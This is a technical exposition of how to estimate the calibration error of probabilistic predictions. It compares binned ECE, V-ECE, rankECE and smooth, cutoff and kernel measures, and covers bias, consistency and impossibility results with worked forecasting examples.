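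The binned ECE has no known direction of bias, because noise raises it and cancellation lowers it. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, trace both problems to one cause. They prove that computing the binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a recalibration function to the test outcomes by minimizing the Brier score, then taking the average distance between the original and recalibrated predictions.

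The fitted function has slope 1 within each bin, although Berta and colleagues describe it as flat, so it shifts every prediction in a bin by the same amount. In the top bin of the 20-day rain record, the mean forecast was 0.85 and the observed frequency was 0.625. The best shift is therefore −0.225, which turns 0.70 into 0.475 and 0.95 into 0.725. Every forecast in the bin moves by 0.225, so the average distance equals the bin's gap.

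Any other recalibration method can replace the bins, and Kängsepp and colleagues recommend trying alternatives. But all such plug-in estimators can overfit. A function fitted to a set of outcomes ends up closer to those outcomes than the true calibration curve is, so part of its distance from the predictions is noise. With one bin per forecast, the function passes through every outcome, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 50% gets an estimated error of 0.50. Using only simpler functions reduces the overfitting, but the true curve may not be among them. Kängsepp and colleagues think it is probably impossible to solve both problems fully, although they found good compromises in their experiments.

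### How V-ECE turns recalibration into a lower bound

V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues propose, also fits a recalibration function. It measures how much the function improves the predictions on outcomes not used in the fitting, rather than how far the function moves the predictions.

The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Perfect recalibration lowers the expected Brier score by exactly the squared calibration error, so

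$$\text{squared error} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] - \min_g\, \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g(f(X)))^2\big],$$

where $g$ ranges over all recalibration functions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to events that happen 80% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 brings the score down to 0.16, and the improvement of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap.

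For absolute error, the improvement has to be proportional to the gap itself. The Brier score doesn't have this property, and Berta and colleagues prove that no other fixed proper loss does either. (A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss.) Every proper loss comes from a concave function, and its improvement grows in proportion to a small gap only where that function has a corner. An absolute-error loss would need a corner at every possible prediction, but a concave function is smooth almost everywhere.

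Their solution is to use a different loss for each original prediction, with the corner placed at that prediction. This sounds elaborate, but in the binary case the improvement on one case comes down to

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(f(X)) - f(X)\big)\,\big(Y - f(X)\big).$$

We can read this as a bet on a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and is priced at the model's probability, $f(X)$. If the recalibrated probability is higher than the price, the bettor buys a ticket and earns $Y - f(X)$. If it is lower, the bettor sells one and earns $f(X) - Y$. If the two are equal, there is no bet. Where the true frequency is $C$, a bet earns $|C - f(X)|$ on average if it is on the right side and loses that amount if it is on the wrong side. A bettor who always picks the right side therefore has an average profit equal to the absolute calibration error.

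Nobody knows for certain which side of a bet is right, so V-ECE has to learn it from data. The analyst splits the cases at random into folds, usually five. For each fold, she fits a recalibration function to the other folds and uses it to bet on the cases in that fold. The estimate is the average profit over all the cases. By default, the recalibration function starts with temperature scaling, which rescales all the log-probabilities by one number, and then corrects the result with a small set of decision trees.

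The analyst fixes each bet before seeing its outcome, so noise in the outcome can't influence which side the analyst chooses. At any prediction, the average profit is at most $|C - f(X)|$, and a bad recalibration function can only lower it. The average estimate is therefore never above the true error, whatever the sample size, calibration curve or recalibration method. This requires independent cases. If random folds split up a week of similar weather, the fitting days carry information about the held-out days, and the estimate can be too high.

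### A worked example with 50 cases

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to 50 events, and 40 of them happen. The simplest recalibration function replaces 0.9 with the observed frequency in the other four folds. If no fold contains more than five of the 10 events that didn't happen, that frequency is always below 0.9, so every bet is to sell. Each of the 40 events that happened then contributes −0.1 and each of the other 10 contributes 0.9, for a total of 5. Dividing by 50 gives an estimate of 0.10. The binned ECE is also 0.10, the difference between 0.9 and the overall observed frequency of 0.80.

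The two estimators differ when it is harder to tell which side to bet on. Suppose 45 of the 50 events happen, matching the predicted frequency of 0.9, with 10, 10, 9, 8 and 8 of them in the five folds. For each fold with 10, the other folds have a frequency of 35/40, or 0.875, so the analyst sells and loses 1 in total. For each fold with 8, the others have a frequency of 37/40, or 0.925, so she buys and again loses 1. For the fold with 9, the others have a frequency of exactly 0.9, so she places no bets. V-ECE is therefore −4/50, or −0.08, while the binned ECE is zero.

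We can learn little about bias from a single sample, so the next table gives averages over all possible samples of 50, using the same simple recalibration function.

| True frequency | True error | Average binned ECE | Average V-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.090 |

V-ECE has no bias when the model is perfectly calibrated, because every bet is then fair. But for the two miscalibrated models, it underestimates the true error by more than the binned ECE overestimates it. When the true frequency is 0.85, the frequency in the 40 fitting cases falls on the wrong side of 0.9 13% of the time and equals 0.9 another 13% of the time. This setup is close to the best case for the binned ECE because all the predictions are the same, so only one bin adds noise and no opposite errors can cancel.

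The guarantee also applies to the average estimate, not to each one. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, about one sample in 40 will contain 10 or more misses, and the V-ECE estimate will then usually be at least 0.10.

### Only the side matters for absolute error

Berta and colleagues work out exactly how much V-ECE loses with an imperfect recalibration function. They call the result the alignment theorem. In the binary case, for a fixed function $g$ and with $f$ short for $f(X)$, the shortfall in absolute error is

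$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|C - f|\,\big(1 - \operatorname{sign}(g(f) - f)\,\operatorname{sign}(C - f)\big)\Big].$$

The factor in parentheses is 0 when $g$ moves the prediction towards the true frequency, 2 when it moves the prediction away, and 1 when it leaves the prediction unchanged. The factor doesn't depend on how far $g$ moves the prediction. But the shortfall in squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(g(f) - C)^2]$, so the recalibrated value itself has to be right.

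If a model gives 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.8, its true absolute error is 0.10 and its true squared error is 0.01.

| Recalibrated value | Average estimate, absolute | Average estimate, squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.030 |
| 0.91 | −0.10 | −0.002 |

A crude recalibration function can therefore give a good estimate of absolute error. It is most likely to misjudge whether the true frequency is above or below the prediction when the two are close, but a mistake there has little effect on the estimate. Estimates of squared error are more sensitive to errors in the recalibrated values. If a model is nearly calibrated, even a small error in those values can exceed the gap they are meant to correct, which makes the estimate negative. In tests by Berta and colleagues, V-ECE recovered a much larger share of the absolute error than of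 the squared error.

The lower bound also lets us choose a recalibration function without knowing the true error. No function's average estimate can exceed the true error, so the function with the highest average comes closest to it. Berta and colleagues compared functions this way across many classifiers. Trying ten functions on one small dataset and reporting the largest result would be a mistake, because the largest of several noisy estimates can easily exceed the true error on average.

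The bets also show the direction of a model's errors. Berta and colleagues split the absolute error into overconfidence, where the class the model favours is less likely than predicted, and underconfidence, where it is more likely. The same procedure estimates each part, and each estimate is, on average, no higher than the true value. In the example with 40 events out of 50, the whole error of 0.10 is overconfidence.

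### What clipping does to the guarantee

Calibration error can't be negative, so V-ECE replaces a negative final estimate with zero. The −0.08 in the worked example becomes 0. For any single dataset, this replacement moves the estimate closer to the true error and never turns an underestimate into an overestimate.

But clipping weakens the guarantee about averages, because it raises the average estimate here as it does for the debiased estimator. Berta and colleagues show that the average clipped estimate exceeds the true error by at most the standard deviation of the raw estimate, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The excess is largest for well-calibrated models and small samples. On their mostly well-calibrated binary classifiers, the raw estimate was negative in 83 of 528 tests for absolute error and in 189 of 528 for squared error.

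They clip only the final estimate, not each fold's result. Clipping each fold would set the negative results to zero and leave the positive ones unchanged. This would bias the estimate upward, and using more folds would not remove that bias.

### rankECE: multiplying neighbouring residuals

For squared error there is a simpler way to get a lower bound, which involves no recalibration function at all. Multiplying the residuals of two cases with the same prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gap. Most models rarely give the same prediction twice, so Chatterjee and Barber use the nearest available substitute. They sort the cases by prediction and multiply the residuals of neighbours. With $p_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest prediction and $y_{(i)}$ for its outcome, their measure is

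$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(y_{(i)} - p_{(i)}\big)\big(y_{(i+1)} - p_{(i+1)}\big).$$

Suppose four forecasts of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80 are followed by rain, no rain, no rain and rain. The residuals (outcome minus forecast) are 0.40, −0.65, −0.70 and 0.20. Multiplying each residual by the next gives −0.26, 0.455 and −0.14. Their sum is 0.055, and dividing by 4 gives an estimate of about 0.014. This method has no bins or other settings to choose.

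rankECE avoids the noise bias of the squared binned estimate because it never multiplies a residual by itself. The random parts of two different residuals are independent and average out, which leaves the product of the two true gaps.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that the average of rankECE lies between zero and the squared calibration error for any sample of at least two cases. The upper limit holds because the product of two numbers is at most the average of their squares. Each case has at most two neighbours, so the products of the gaps can't add up to more than the sum of the squared gaps.

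The lower limit comes from holding fixed the predictions just outside two neighbouring cases. The two cases are then independent draws from the population between those predictions, arranged in order. Their order doesn't affect the product of their gaps, so the product's average is the square of the mean gap in that interval, which can't be negative. Opposite errors can still cancel, but only within that short interval. With four or more cases, the average is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated, whereas the binned error can be zero even if it isn't.

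When predictions repeat, Chatterjee and Barber put the tied cases in random order, or average over all orders. The forecaster who says 0.60 and 0.65 equally often, when the true frequencies are 0.70 and 0.55, has a squared calibration error of 0.01, but the debiased estimator with both forecasts in one bin averages about zero. With ten days of each forecast, 18 of the 19 neighbouring pairs share the same forecast, and their products average 0.01. The one mixed pair averages −0.01. rankECE therefore averages 0.17/20, or 0.0085, and gets closer to 0.01 with more days. On the 50 cases with a prediction of 0.9 and 40 events, averaging over all orders gives 0.0066. That is 49/50 of the debiased estimate, because 50 cases have only 49 neighbouring pairs.

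### How far below the truth can rankECE fall?

The answer depends on how much the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal goes up and down. Its total variation is the sum of all its rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the average of rankECE is below the squared error by at most

$$\frac{\text{total variation} + 1}{n}.$$

This follows from replacing each product of neighbouring gaps with the square of the first gap. Since no gap exceeds 1, each replacement changes the sum by at most the difference between the two gaps, and these differences add up to at most the total variation. The extra 1 accounts for the last case, which has no neighbour after it.

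If the calibration curve never falls, the total variation of the gap is at most 2, since the curve and the diagonal each rise by at most 1. With 200 cases, the shortfall is then at most 3/200, or 0.015. That is larger than the squared error of a model that is off by 0.1 everywhere, which is 0.01. But the bound allows for gaps as large as 1. If no gap exceeds 0.1, the same argument gives a shortfall of at most about 0.001.

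Chatterjee and Barber derive the large-sample distribution of rankECE for a perfectly calibrated model. For such a model, random scatter is a bigger problem than bias. With 200 predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of rankECE is about 0.013, which is larger than the squared calibration error of a model that is off by 0.1 (0.01). The debiased estimator with 10 bins has a standard deviation of roughly 0.004 on the same data. rankECE compares only neighbouring predictions, which avoids most of the cancellation but gives up the averaging within bins that reduces noise.

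### Is an underestimate any safer?

For some users, an estimator that is too low on average is more dangerous than one that is too high. Suppose a hospital approves any diagnostic model with an estimated calibration error below 0.04. In the table for 50 cases, the model with a true error of 0.05 has an average V-ECE of 0.030, so the hospital would often approve it. The average binned ECE is 0.057, so a hospital using that estimator would reject the model more often. A high V-ECE is good evidence against a model because overfitting can't explain it, but a low V-ECE may only mean that there were too few cases to learn which side the errors were on.

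rankECE has the same limitation. Chatterjee and Barber construct a model whose predictions are alternately too low and too high by the same amount, switching back and forth many times between 0 and 1. If the errors are 0.2 and the pattern repeats 2,000 times, the squared error is 0.04. With 200 cases, however, their bound puts the average of rankECE at no more than 0.0002. V-ECE would also miss nearly all of this error, because so few cases can't reveal which side is right at each prediction. Real models are unlikely to behave like this, but nothing in the 200 cases rules it out.

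Certifying that a model is safe to rely on requires an upper bound on its calibration error. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on upper bounds for this reason. Such a bound needs an assumption that the lower bounds do not, because showing that a model is well calibrated means ruling out any error that doesn't show up in the data, while finding some of the error is enough to show that it is miscalibrated.

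Their first method assumes a known limit on the total variation of the calibration curve. If higher predictions never go with lower frequencies, the limit is 1. Ciosek and colleagues consider this reasonable for a trained classifier, though no finite sample can verify it. The analyst fits a calibration curve on one part of the data, measures its average distance from the predictions on another part, and adds allowances for errors in the fitted curve and for sampling noise. These allowances can be too large for the method to certify a small error. The allowance for extending the fit from the sample to the population is about 0.15 by itself with 1,000 cases for fitting, a total variation of 1 for both the true and the fitted curve, and 95% confidence overall, so the method could not certify an error below 0.05.

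The second method makes no assumption about the original model but adds a little random noise to each of its predictions. The noise blends the outcomes of nearby predictions, which forces the calibration curve to be smooth. If the noise has scale $h$, the slope of the new curve can't exceed $1/(2h)$, or 50 when $h$ is 0.01. This gives tighter bounds, and Ciosek and colleagues found that realistic amounts of noise barely reduced the classifier's performance. The certificate covers only the noisy predictions, so a hospital that relied on it would have to use them instead of the originals.

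## Does the estimate approach the true error as the data grow?

A consistent estimator converges to the true calibration error as the sample grows, but this promise has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, pointwise consistency, concerns one model and one population at a time. With enough data, the estimate gets as close to the true error as we like, but how much is enough may depend on the population. The strong version, uniform consistency, requires a single sample size that is enough for every population. If $\hat E_n$ is the estimate from $n$ outcomes and $E(P)$ is the true error in population $P$, then for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$,

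$$\text{pointwise: } \Pr_P\big(|\hat E_n - E(P)| > \varepsilon\big) \to 0 \text{ for each } P, \qquad \text{uniform: } \sup_P\, \Pr_P\big(|\hat E_n - E(P)| > \varepsilon\big) \to 0.$$

The $\sup_P$ picks out the worst population at each sample size.

In Chatterjee and Barber's wave-like model, predictions are alternately too low and too high, and the squared error is 0.04. If the pattern repeats 2,000 times, their bounds guarantee that rankECE averages at least 0.036 with about 400,000 outcomes. If it repeats 20 million times, the average with 400,000 outcomes is below 0.00001, and the same guarantee requires about 4 billion outcomes. No single sample size is large enough for every wave, although each wave can be detected with enough data. An analyst who has 400,000 outcomes and an estimate near zero therefore can't tell whether the model is calibrated or the pattern repeats too often for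 the sample to detect.

### Fixed bins settle on the wrong number

With a fixed set of bins, binned ECE converges to the binned error, which can be far below the true error. More data removes the noise, but positive and negative errors still cancel within bins. When the miscalibration follows a wave with 100 repeats, Chatterjee and Barber's bound for any ten bins puts the limit of the squared version at 0.004 or less, a tenth of the true value. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample for any set of bins, so no choice of fixed bins avoids the problem.

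*Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls binned ECE consistent when the number of bins is allowed to grow with the sample. This is compatible with two earlier papers that report inconsistency. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) states that equal-width and equal-mass binning are known to be inconsistent, and cites Vaicenavicius and colleagues. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, cite the same work for the narrower claim that binned ECE is inconsistent in many situations.

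For the estimate to approach the true error, the bins must become narrower, so that opposite errors no longer cancel within a bin. *Can we trust our models?* proves that the estimate then converges if the slope of the calibration curve never exceeds some limit $L$. Under this condition, the average frequency in a bin differs from the frequency at the bin's mean prediction by at most $L$ times the bin's width, which shrinks to zero. The proof lets the sample grow to infinity before it increases the number of bins, so it doesn't show how quickly an analyst with a finite sample can add bins.

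The number of cases in each bin must also grow, or the noise never averages out. Chatterjee and Barber show that noise moves the average of the squared estimate by at most $B/n$ with $B$ bins and $n$ cases, so the number of bins has to grow more slowly than the sample. If every bin holds 20 cases, the noise bias for the perfect forecaster with evenly spread predictions is as large with 200,000 outcomes as with 200. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) similarly concludes that if the number of cases per bin stays bounded, a significance test based on binned ECE is either inconsistent or unable to detect some kinds of miscalibration, however much data there is.

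Chatterjee and Barber tried several rules for choosing the number of bins on simulated forecasts with known calibration curves. With 10 bins, the squared estimate stayed inaccurate on curves that oscillate quickly. With one bin for every 20 cases, it stayed too high at every sample size. With $\sqrt{n}$ or $n^{1/3}$ bins, it eventually came close to the true error, but more complicated curves needed much larger samples.

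### Which estimators converge?

Chatterjee and Barber prove that rankECE, which multiplies the residuals of neighbouring predictions, converges to the squared calibration error for every fixed model and population, even if the calibration curve is highly discontinuous. The proof uses Lusin's theorem, which implies that for any small $\varepsilon$, the gap between the curve and the diagonal equals some continuous function except on a set of predictions with probability below $\varepsilon$. This function changes by less than $\varepsilon$ between any two points in $[0,1]$ closer than some distance $\delta$. The sorted predictions all lie between 0 and 1, so at most $1/\delta$ neighbouring pairs can be further apart than $\delta$. In a large enough sample, nearly all neighbours have nearly equal gaps, so the product of their gaps is close to the square of either one.

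The proof also shows why the guarantee is only the weak one. The sample has to be large compared with $1/\delta$, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small if the curve oscillates quickly enough. The obstacle is the distance between rankECE's average and the true error, which can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows. Random scatter around that average is limited in any population, and with 10,000 outcomes rankECE is within 0.031 of the average at least 95% of the time.

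The same reasoning works for binned ECE. If the bins narrow towards zero width and their number grows more slowly than the sample, binned ECE converges to the true error for every fixed population, whether or not the calibration curve is continuous. We need a limit on the curve's slope only to say how fast the estimate converges.

Popordanoska and colleagues replace bins with smoothing. To estimate the frequency of the event at a prediction $p_j$, they take a weighted average of all the other outcomes,

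$$\hat C(p_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(p_j; p_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{i \neq j} k(p_j; p_i)},$$

and then average the distance between $\hat C(p_j)$ and $p_j$ over all cases. The weight $k(p_j; p_i)$ is the height at $p_j$ of a beta distribution that peaks at $p_i$, and a bandwidth $h$ sets its width. With $h = 0.01$, the distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.05 when $p_i$ is 0.5 and about 0.02 when $p_i$ is 0.95. For more than two classes they use a Dirichlet distribution, the multiclass version of the beta, so the method can also estimate full multiclass calibration error.

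The proof that this estimator is consistent assumes that the density of the predictions is Lipschitz, which means that its slope is bounded. It also requires the bandwidth to shrink to zero as the sample grows, but slowly enough that the number of outcomes within the bandwidth keeps rising. The numerator of $\hat C$ also depends on the calibration curve, so the proof seems to need that curve to be somewhat smooth too. The Lipschitz condition fails for a forecaster who rounds, because her predictions have no density, and it is doubtful for a very confident neural network, whose predictions cluster near 1.

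Popordanoska and colleagues also claim that the estimate converges at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, with a bias of order $1/n$, or $1/n^2$ after a correction. They take these rates from the theory of U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of cases. That theory applies directly when the bandwidth is fixed, but then the estimate converges to the error of a smoothed calibration curve, which may differ from the true error. Shrinking the bandwidth removes the smoothing but leaves fewer outcomes in each average. In general, a bias of order $1/n^2$ relative to the true error would require a bandwidth so small that each average contained only a few outcomes. Popordanoska and colleagues report convergence rates close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in their experiments, which is plausible for smooth curves, but these results don't guarantee that rate for every curve.

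V-ECE converges to the true absolute error if, with enough data, its recalibration method correctly identifies whether the true frequency is above or below the predicted probability for almost every prediction. A recalibration function that is too simple to fit the true calibration curve may never do this, no matter how many outcomes it is fitted to.

### Two worlds that a sample can't tell apart

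No estimator can satisfy the strong guarantee for continuous predictions. Suppose a model's predictions all lie very close to a value $c$. In world A, each outcome is drawn at random with the predicted probability, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its squared calibration error is 0.

In world B, the predictions come from a list of $N$ distinct values near $c$, where $N$ is enormous, and every value has a fixed outcome. Imagine that someone chose these outcomes in advance by flipping one coin for each value, at the stated probability. From then on, it might always rain after a forecast of 0.5000013 and never after 0.5000014. If it always rains after a forecast of $p$, the squared gap there is $(1-p)^2$, and if it never rains, the squared gap is $p^2$. The first happens with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so the average squared gap is

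$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) \approx c(1-c).$$

For predictions near 0.5, the squared error in world B is therefore about 0.25, which means that every prediction is off by about 0.5.

Suppose an analyst draws $n$ cases. The chance that any prediction repeats is at most $n(n-1)/(2N)$, which is about 1 in 2,000 for a million cases and a list of $N = 10^{15}$ values. If no prediction repeats, the analyst sees the result of each coin flip only once in either world, so the data look the same in both. The analyst could tell whether the outcome was fixed only from a second case with exactly the same prediction.

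Any estimator therefore has nearly the same average in both worlds. If that average is $t$, it is off by $t$ in world A and by $|c(1-c) - t|$ in world B. These two errors add up to at least $c(1-c)$, so one of them must be at least half of that. Chatterjee and Barber adapt this argument from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, and obtain

$$\sup_P \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat E_n] - \text{squared calibration error}\,\Big| \;\geq\; \frac{c(1-c)}{2}.$$

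The bound is 0.125 for predictions near 0.5 and 0.045 for predictions near 0.9. It doesn't depend on $n$, so more data can't lower it. The whole distribution of estimates, not only its average, is nearly the same in the two worlds, so in at least one of them the estimate must miss by at least $c(1-c)/2$ about half the time or more.

rankECE still converges for each fixed population, because a large enough sample from any particular list contains repeats. With $10^{12}$ values, repeats start to appear at around a million cases. But for any sample size, there is a list long enough to hide the difference.

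### What a guarantee would require of the model

If a uniformly consistent estimator existed, an analyst could use it to achieve a low calibration error with high probability. She would train any model on half of her data and estimate its calibration error on the other half. She would keep the model if the estimate was low, and otherwise always forecast the overall frequency of the event, which is nearly calibrated in any population.

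Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that no procedure can offer such a guarantee for most kinds of model. If a procedure guarantees a low true calibration error in every population, the models it returns from a sample of $n$ cases must usually place most of their predictions on at most $n^2$ distinct values. This limit is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because a sample of $n$ cases rarely contains the same value twice when there are many more than $n^2$ equally likely values.

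The result also applies to recalibration. For events close to coin flips, the inequality rules out a guarantee for continuous models if the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure add up to less than about 0.046. Platt scaling applied to continuous predictions returns continuous predictions, so it can't guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, however large the sample. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) had already shown that some form of binning is necessary and sufficient for calibration guarantees that hold in every population.

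### Which assumptions restore the promise?

World B has a calibration curve that jumps between 0 and 1 an enormous number of times. Each assumption in this table excludes such curves. In the table, "gap" means the calibration curve minus the diagonal, and all the guarantees are for squared error.

| Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The slope of the gap never exceeds $L$ in size | $B$ equal-width bins hide at most $L^2/(4B^2)$ |
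| The total variation of the gap is at most $V$ | rankECE is too low by at most $(V+1)/n$ on average |
| The calibration curve never falls | rankECE is too low by at most $3/n$ on average |
| The model uses only $K$ distinct predictions | Grouping cases by prediction hides nothing, and noise adds at most $K/(4n)$ on average |

If $L$, $V$ or $K$ is known in advance, we can choose a sample size that works for every population that meets the assumption. Data can sometimes refute the first three assumptions but can't confirm them, as Kumar and colleagues point out for smoothness.

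A smooth curve is plausible when cases with a prediction of 0.731 differ little from cases with 0.732. It is less plausible when the model contains a sharp rule. For example, a diagnostic model might give every patient with a positive blood test a prediction above 0.8. Patients just above and just below 0.8 would then differ in an important way, and the frequency of disease could jump there. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) shows that a limit on the calibration curve's slope also makes it possible to bound the true error from above and below using the smooth calibration error, which is easier to estimate.

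Bounded variation is the weakest of the three assumptions about the curve, since any curve that satisfies the slope or monotonicity assumption also satisfies it. It allows jumps as long as their total size is limited. Chatterjee and Barber consider it mild because standard classifiers usually learn smooth or monotone prediction functions. That argument isn't convincing, because the assumption concerns how outcomes vary with the predictions, and they may not vary smoothly even when the prediction function is smooth, as in the paper's own wave example, where the prediction function is a straight line. Still, an analyst can choose a large $V$ when data are plentiful. With $V = 10$, the shortfall is at most 0.0011 for 10,000 outcomes, but it could be as large as 0.055 for 200, which is more than the squared error of 0.04 for a model that is off by 0.2 everywhere. Chatterjee and Barber leave open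 whether bounded variation is exactly the right condition for separating miscalibration that an analyst can detect with a finite sample from miscalibration that they can't.

Monotonicity is a natural assumption for a model trained to rank cases by risk. Rossellini and colleagues argue that decision rules should be monotone too, since nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. That is a good reason to ignore non-monotone rules, but real calibration curves can still fall. For example, a model might overestimate risk in one hospital ward and underestimate it in another. If most predictions of 0.65 come from the first ward and most predictions of 0.60 come from the second, the curve can fall between those two values. The forecaster who says 0.60 and 0.65 has such a curve, which isn't monotone but has small total variation.

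### Why rounding solves the problem

The assumption of few distinct predictions is the only one in the table that an analyst can verify, by inspecting the model's output. A forecaster who rounds to multiples of 5% uses only 21 probabilities, so each soon repeats. If the forecast were 70% on 100 days, it would rain on about 70 of them in world A, and on either all or none of them in world B.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that with $K$ distinct predictions and $n$ outcomes, the average distance between the observed and true frequencies is at most $\sqrt{K/(2n)}$ in any population. For 21 distinct predictions and 10,000 outcomes, that is 0.032. They also show that if the predictions are continuous, any bound on this distance that holds in every population must usually be at least the average variance of the outcomes. For predictions near 0.5, this minimum is 0.25, whatever the sample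 size.

For this to work, the forecaster has to issue the rounded probabilities. If the analyst rounds only when she evaluates the forecasts, she is using fixed bins again, and errors within a bin can cancel. Rounding the forecasts usually makes them only slightly less accurate. If a forecaster is calibrated and her predictions are evenly spread, rounding them to the nearest 5% raises her Brier score by about 0.0002.

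Rounding also removes the miscalibration in world B. If all the predictions there round to 50%, it rains after about half of them, so the rounded forecasts are calibrated. All of the error was in the digits that rounding removed, which someone who acts only on forecasts above 80% would never have used.

Kumar and colleagues built a recalibration method on this idea. It fits a smooth recalibration function, then sorts that function's outputs into bins and replaces each output with the average output in its bin. The final model has only as many distinct predictions as there are bins, so an analyst can estimate its calibration error without assuming anything about the curve. With 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and about one fifth as large on ImageNet. But 100 distinct predictions are harder to check than 21, because with 10,000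 outcomes the bound on the average distance between observed and true frequencies rises from 0.032 to 0.071.

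## Would a different measure of miscalibration be easier to estimate?

When predictions are continuous, no estimator of the true calibration error can offer a guarantee that holds in every population. Some researchers have therefore changed what they estimate. Most of their measures belong to one family. The analyst picks a set $\mathcal{W}$ of weighting functions, each of which assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to every possible prediction. The measure is the largest average of weight times residual (outcome minus prediction) that any function in the set can reach:

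$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathcal{W}} = \sup_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \mathbb{E}\big[w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\big].$$

We can read the weights as bets, like those in V-ECE, where 1 means buying a ticket, −1 means selling one and 0.3 means buying three tenths of one. The measure is the average profit of the best strategy in the set. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every strategy breaks even on average and the measure is zero. If the set contains all functions with weights between −1 and 1, the best strategy buys a whole ticket whenever the prediction is too low and sells one whenever it is too high. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* proves that the measure then equals the true calibration error.

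The set of all functions is too large to estimate with. In a sample where no prediction repeats, some function in the set fits every outcome, so the estimated error is large even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, as it is for binned ECE with one bin per forecast. A smaller set is less able to fit chance variation in the outcomes. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the difficulty depends on how easily the set can be learned from data. For sets of yes-or-no rules, the usual measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can split in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. The set of all functions has an infinite VC dimension.

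### Three smaller sets

Smooth calibration error allows only weights that change slowly, so that two predictions never differ in weight by more than they differ in value:

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_{|w(p)-w(q)| \le |p-q|} \mathbb{E}\big[w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\big].$$

Cutoff Calibration Error, which Rossellini and colleagues introduced, adds up the residuals over a range of predictions and takes the worst range:

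$$\mathrm{Cutoff} = \sup_{\text{intervals } I} \Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\big]\Big|.$$

Kernel calibration error starts from a kernel $k(p,q)$, a function that says how similar two predictions are. Each kernel defines a space of weighting functions, and the best function of limited size in that space gives

$$\mathrm{KCE}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(f(X), f(X'))\,(Y - f(X))\,(Y' - f(X'))\big],$$

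where $(X', Y')$ is a second, independent case.

This table shows how much these measures differ for a forecaster who predicts 0.60 and 0.65 equally often when the true frequencies are 0.70 and 0.55, respectively. The kernel is the Laplace kernel $e^{-|p-q|}$.

| Measure | Value for this forecaster | Size of the estimation error with $n$ outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.10 | no rate holds in every population |
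| Cutoff | 0.05 | about $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Kernel | 0.016 | about $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Smooth | 0.0025 | about $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

The smooth error is small because the two forecasts are only 0.05 apart, so their weights can differ by at most 0.05. The best interval contains 0.60 but not 0.65, so it captures half of the true error. The same forecaster can therefore have a smooth error of 0.0025 and an interval error of 0.05.

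For the kernel measure, Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, give an unbiased estimator of the squared error. It averages the kernel times the product of residuals over all pairs of different cases:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} k(p_i, p_j)\,(y_i - p_i)(y_j - p_j).$$

Like rankECE, this estimator never multiplies a residual by itself, so noise adds nothing on average. It uses every pair of predictions, whereas rankECE uses only neighbouring ones. It also works for full multiclass calibration, where most bins would be empty, because it doesn't need to estimate the calibration curve. *CalibrationErrors.jl*, a package with Python and R interfaces, implements this estimator and a biased version that includes the squared residuals.

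An estimate of the kernel calibration error is hard to interpret. Widmann and colleagues say that calibration errors generally have no meaningful unit or scale. That is fair for the kernel version but too harsh on the true calibration error. They instead use the estimate as a test statistic and report how likely a calibrated model would be to produce a value at least that large. The result also depends on the kernel, which the user chooses.

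Cutoff is easy to compute by hand. We sort the cases by prediction and keep a running total of the residuals, starting from zero. The sample value is the difference between the highest and lowest totals, divided by $n$. Rossellini and colleagues prove that in any population the sample value is within $(20 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence this bound is $22.4/\sqrt{n}$, which is useless for samples of fewer than about 500 because it is above 1.

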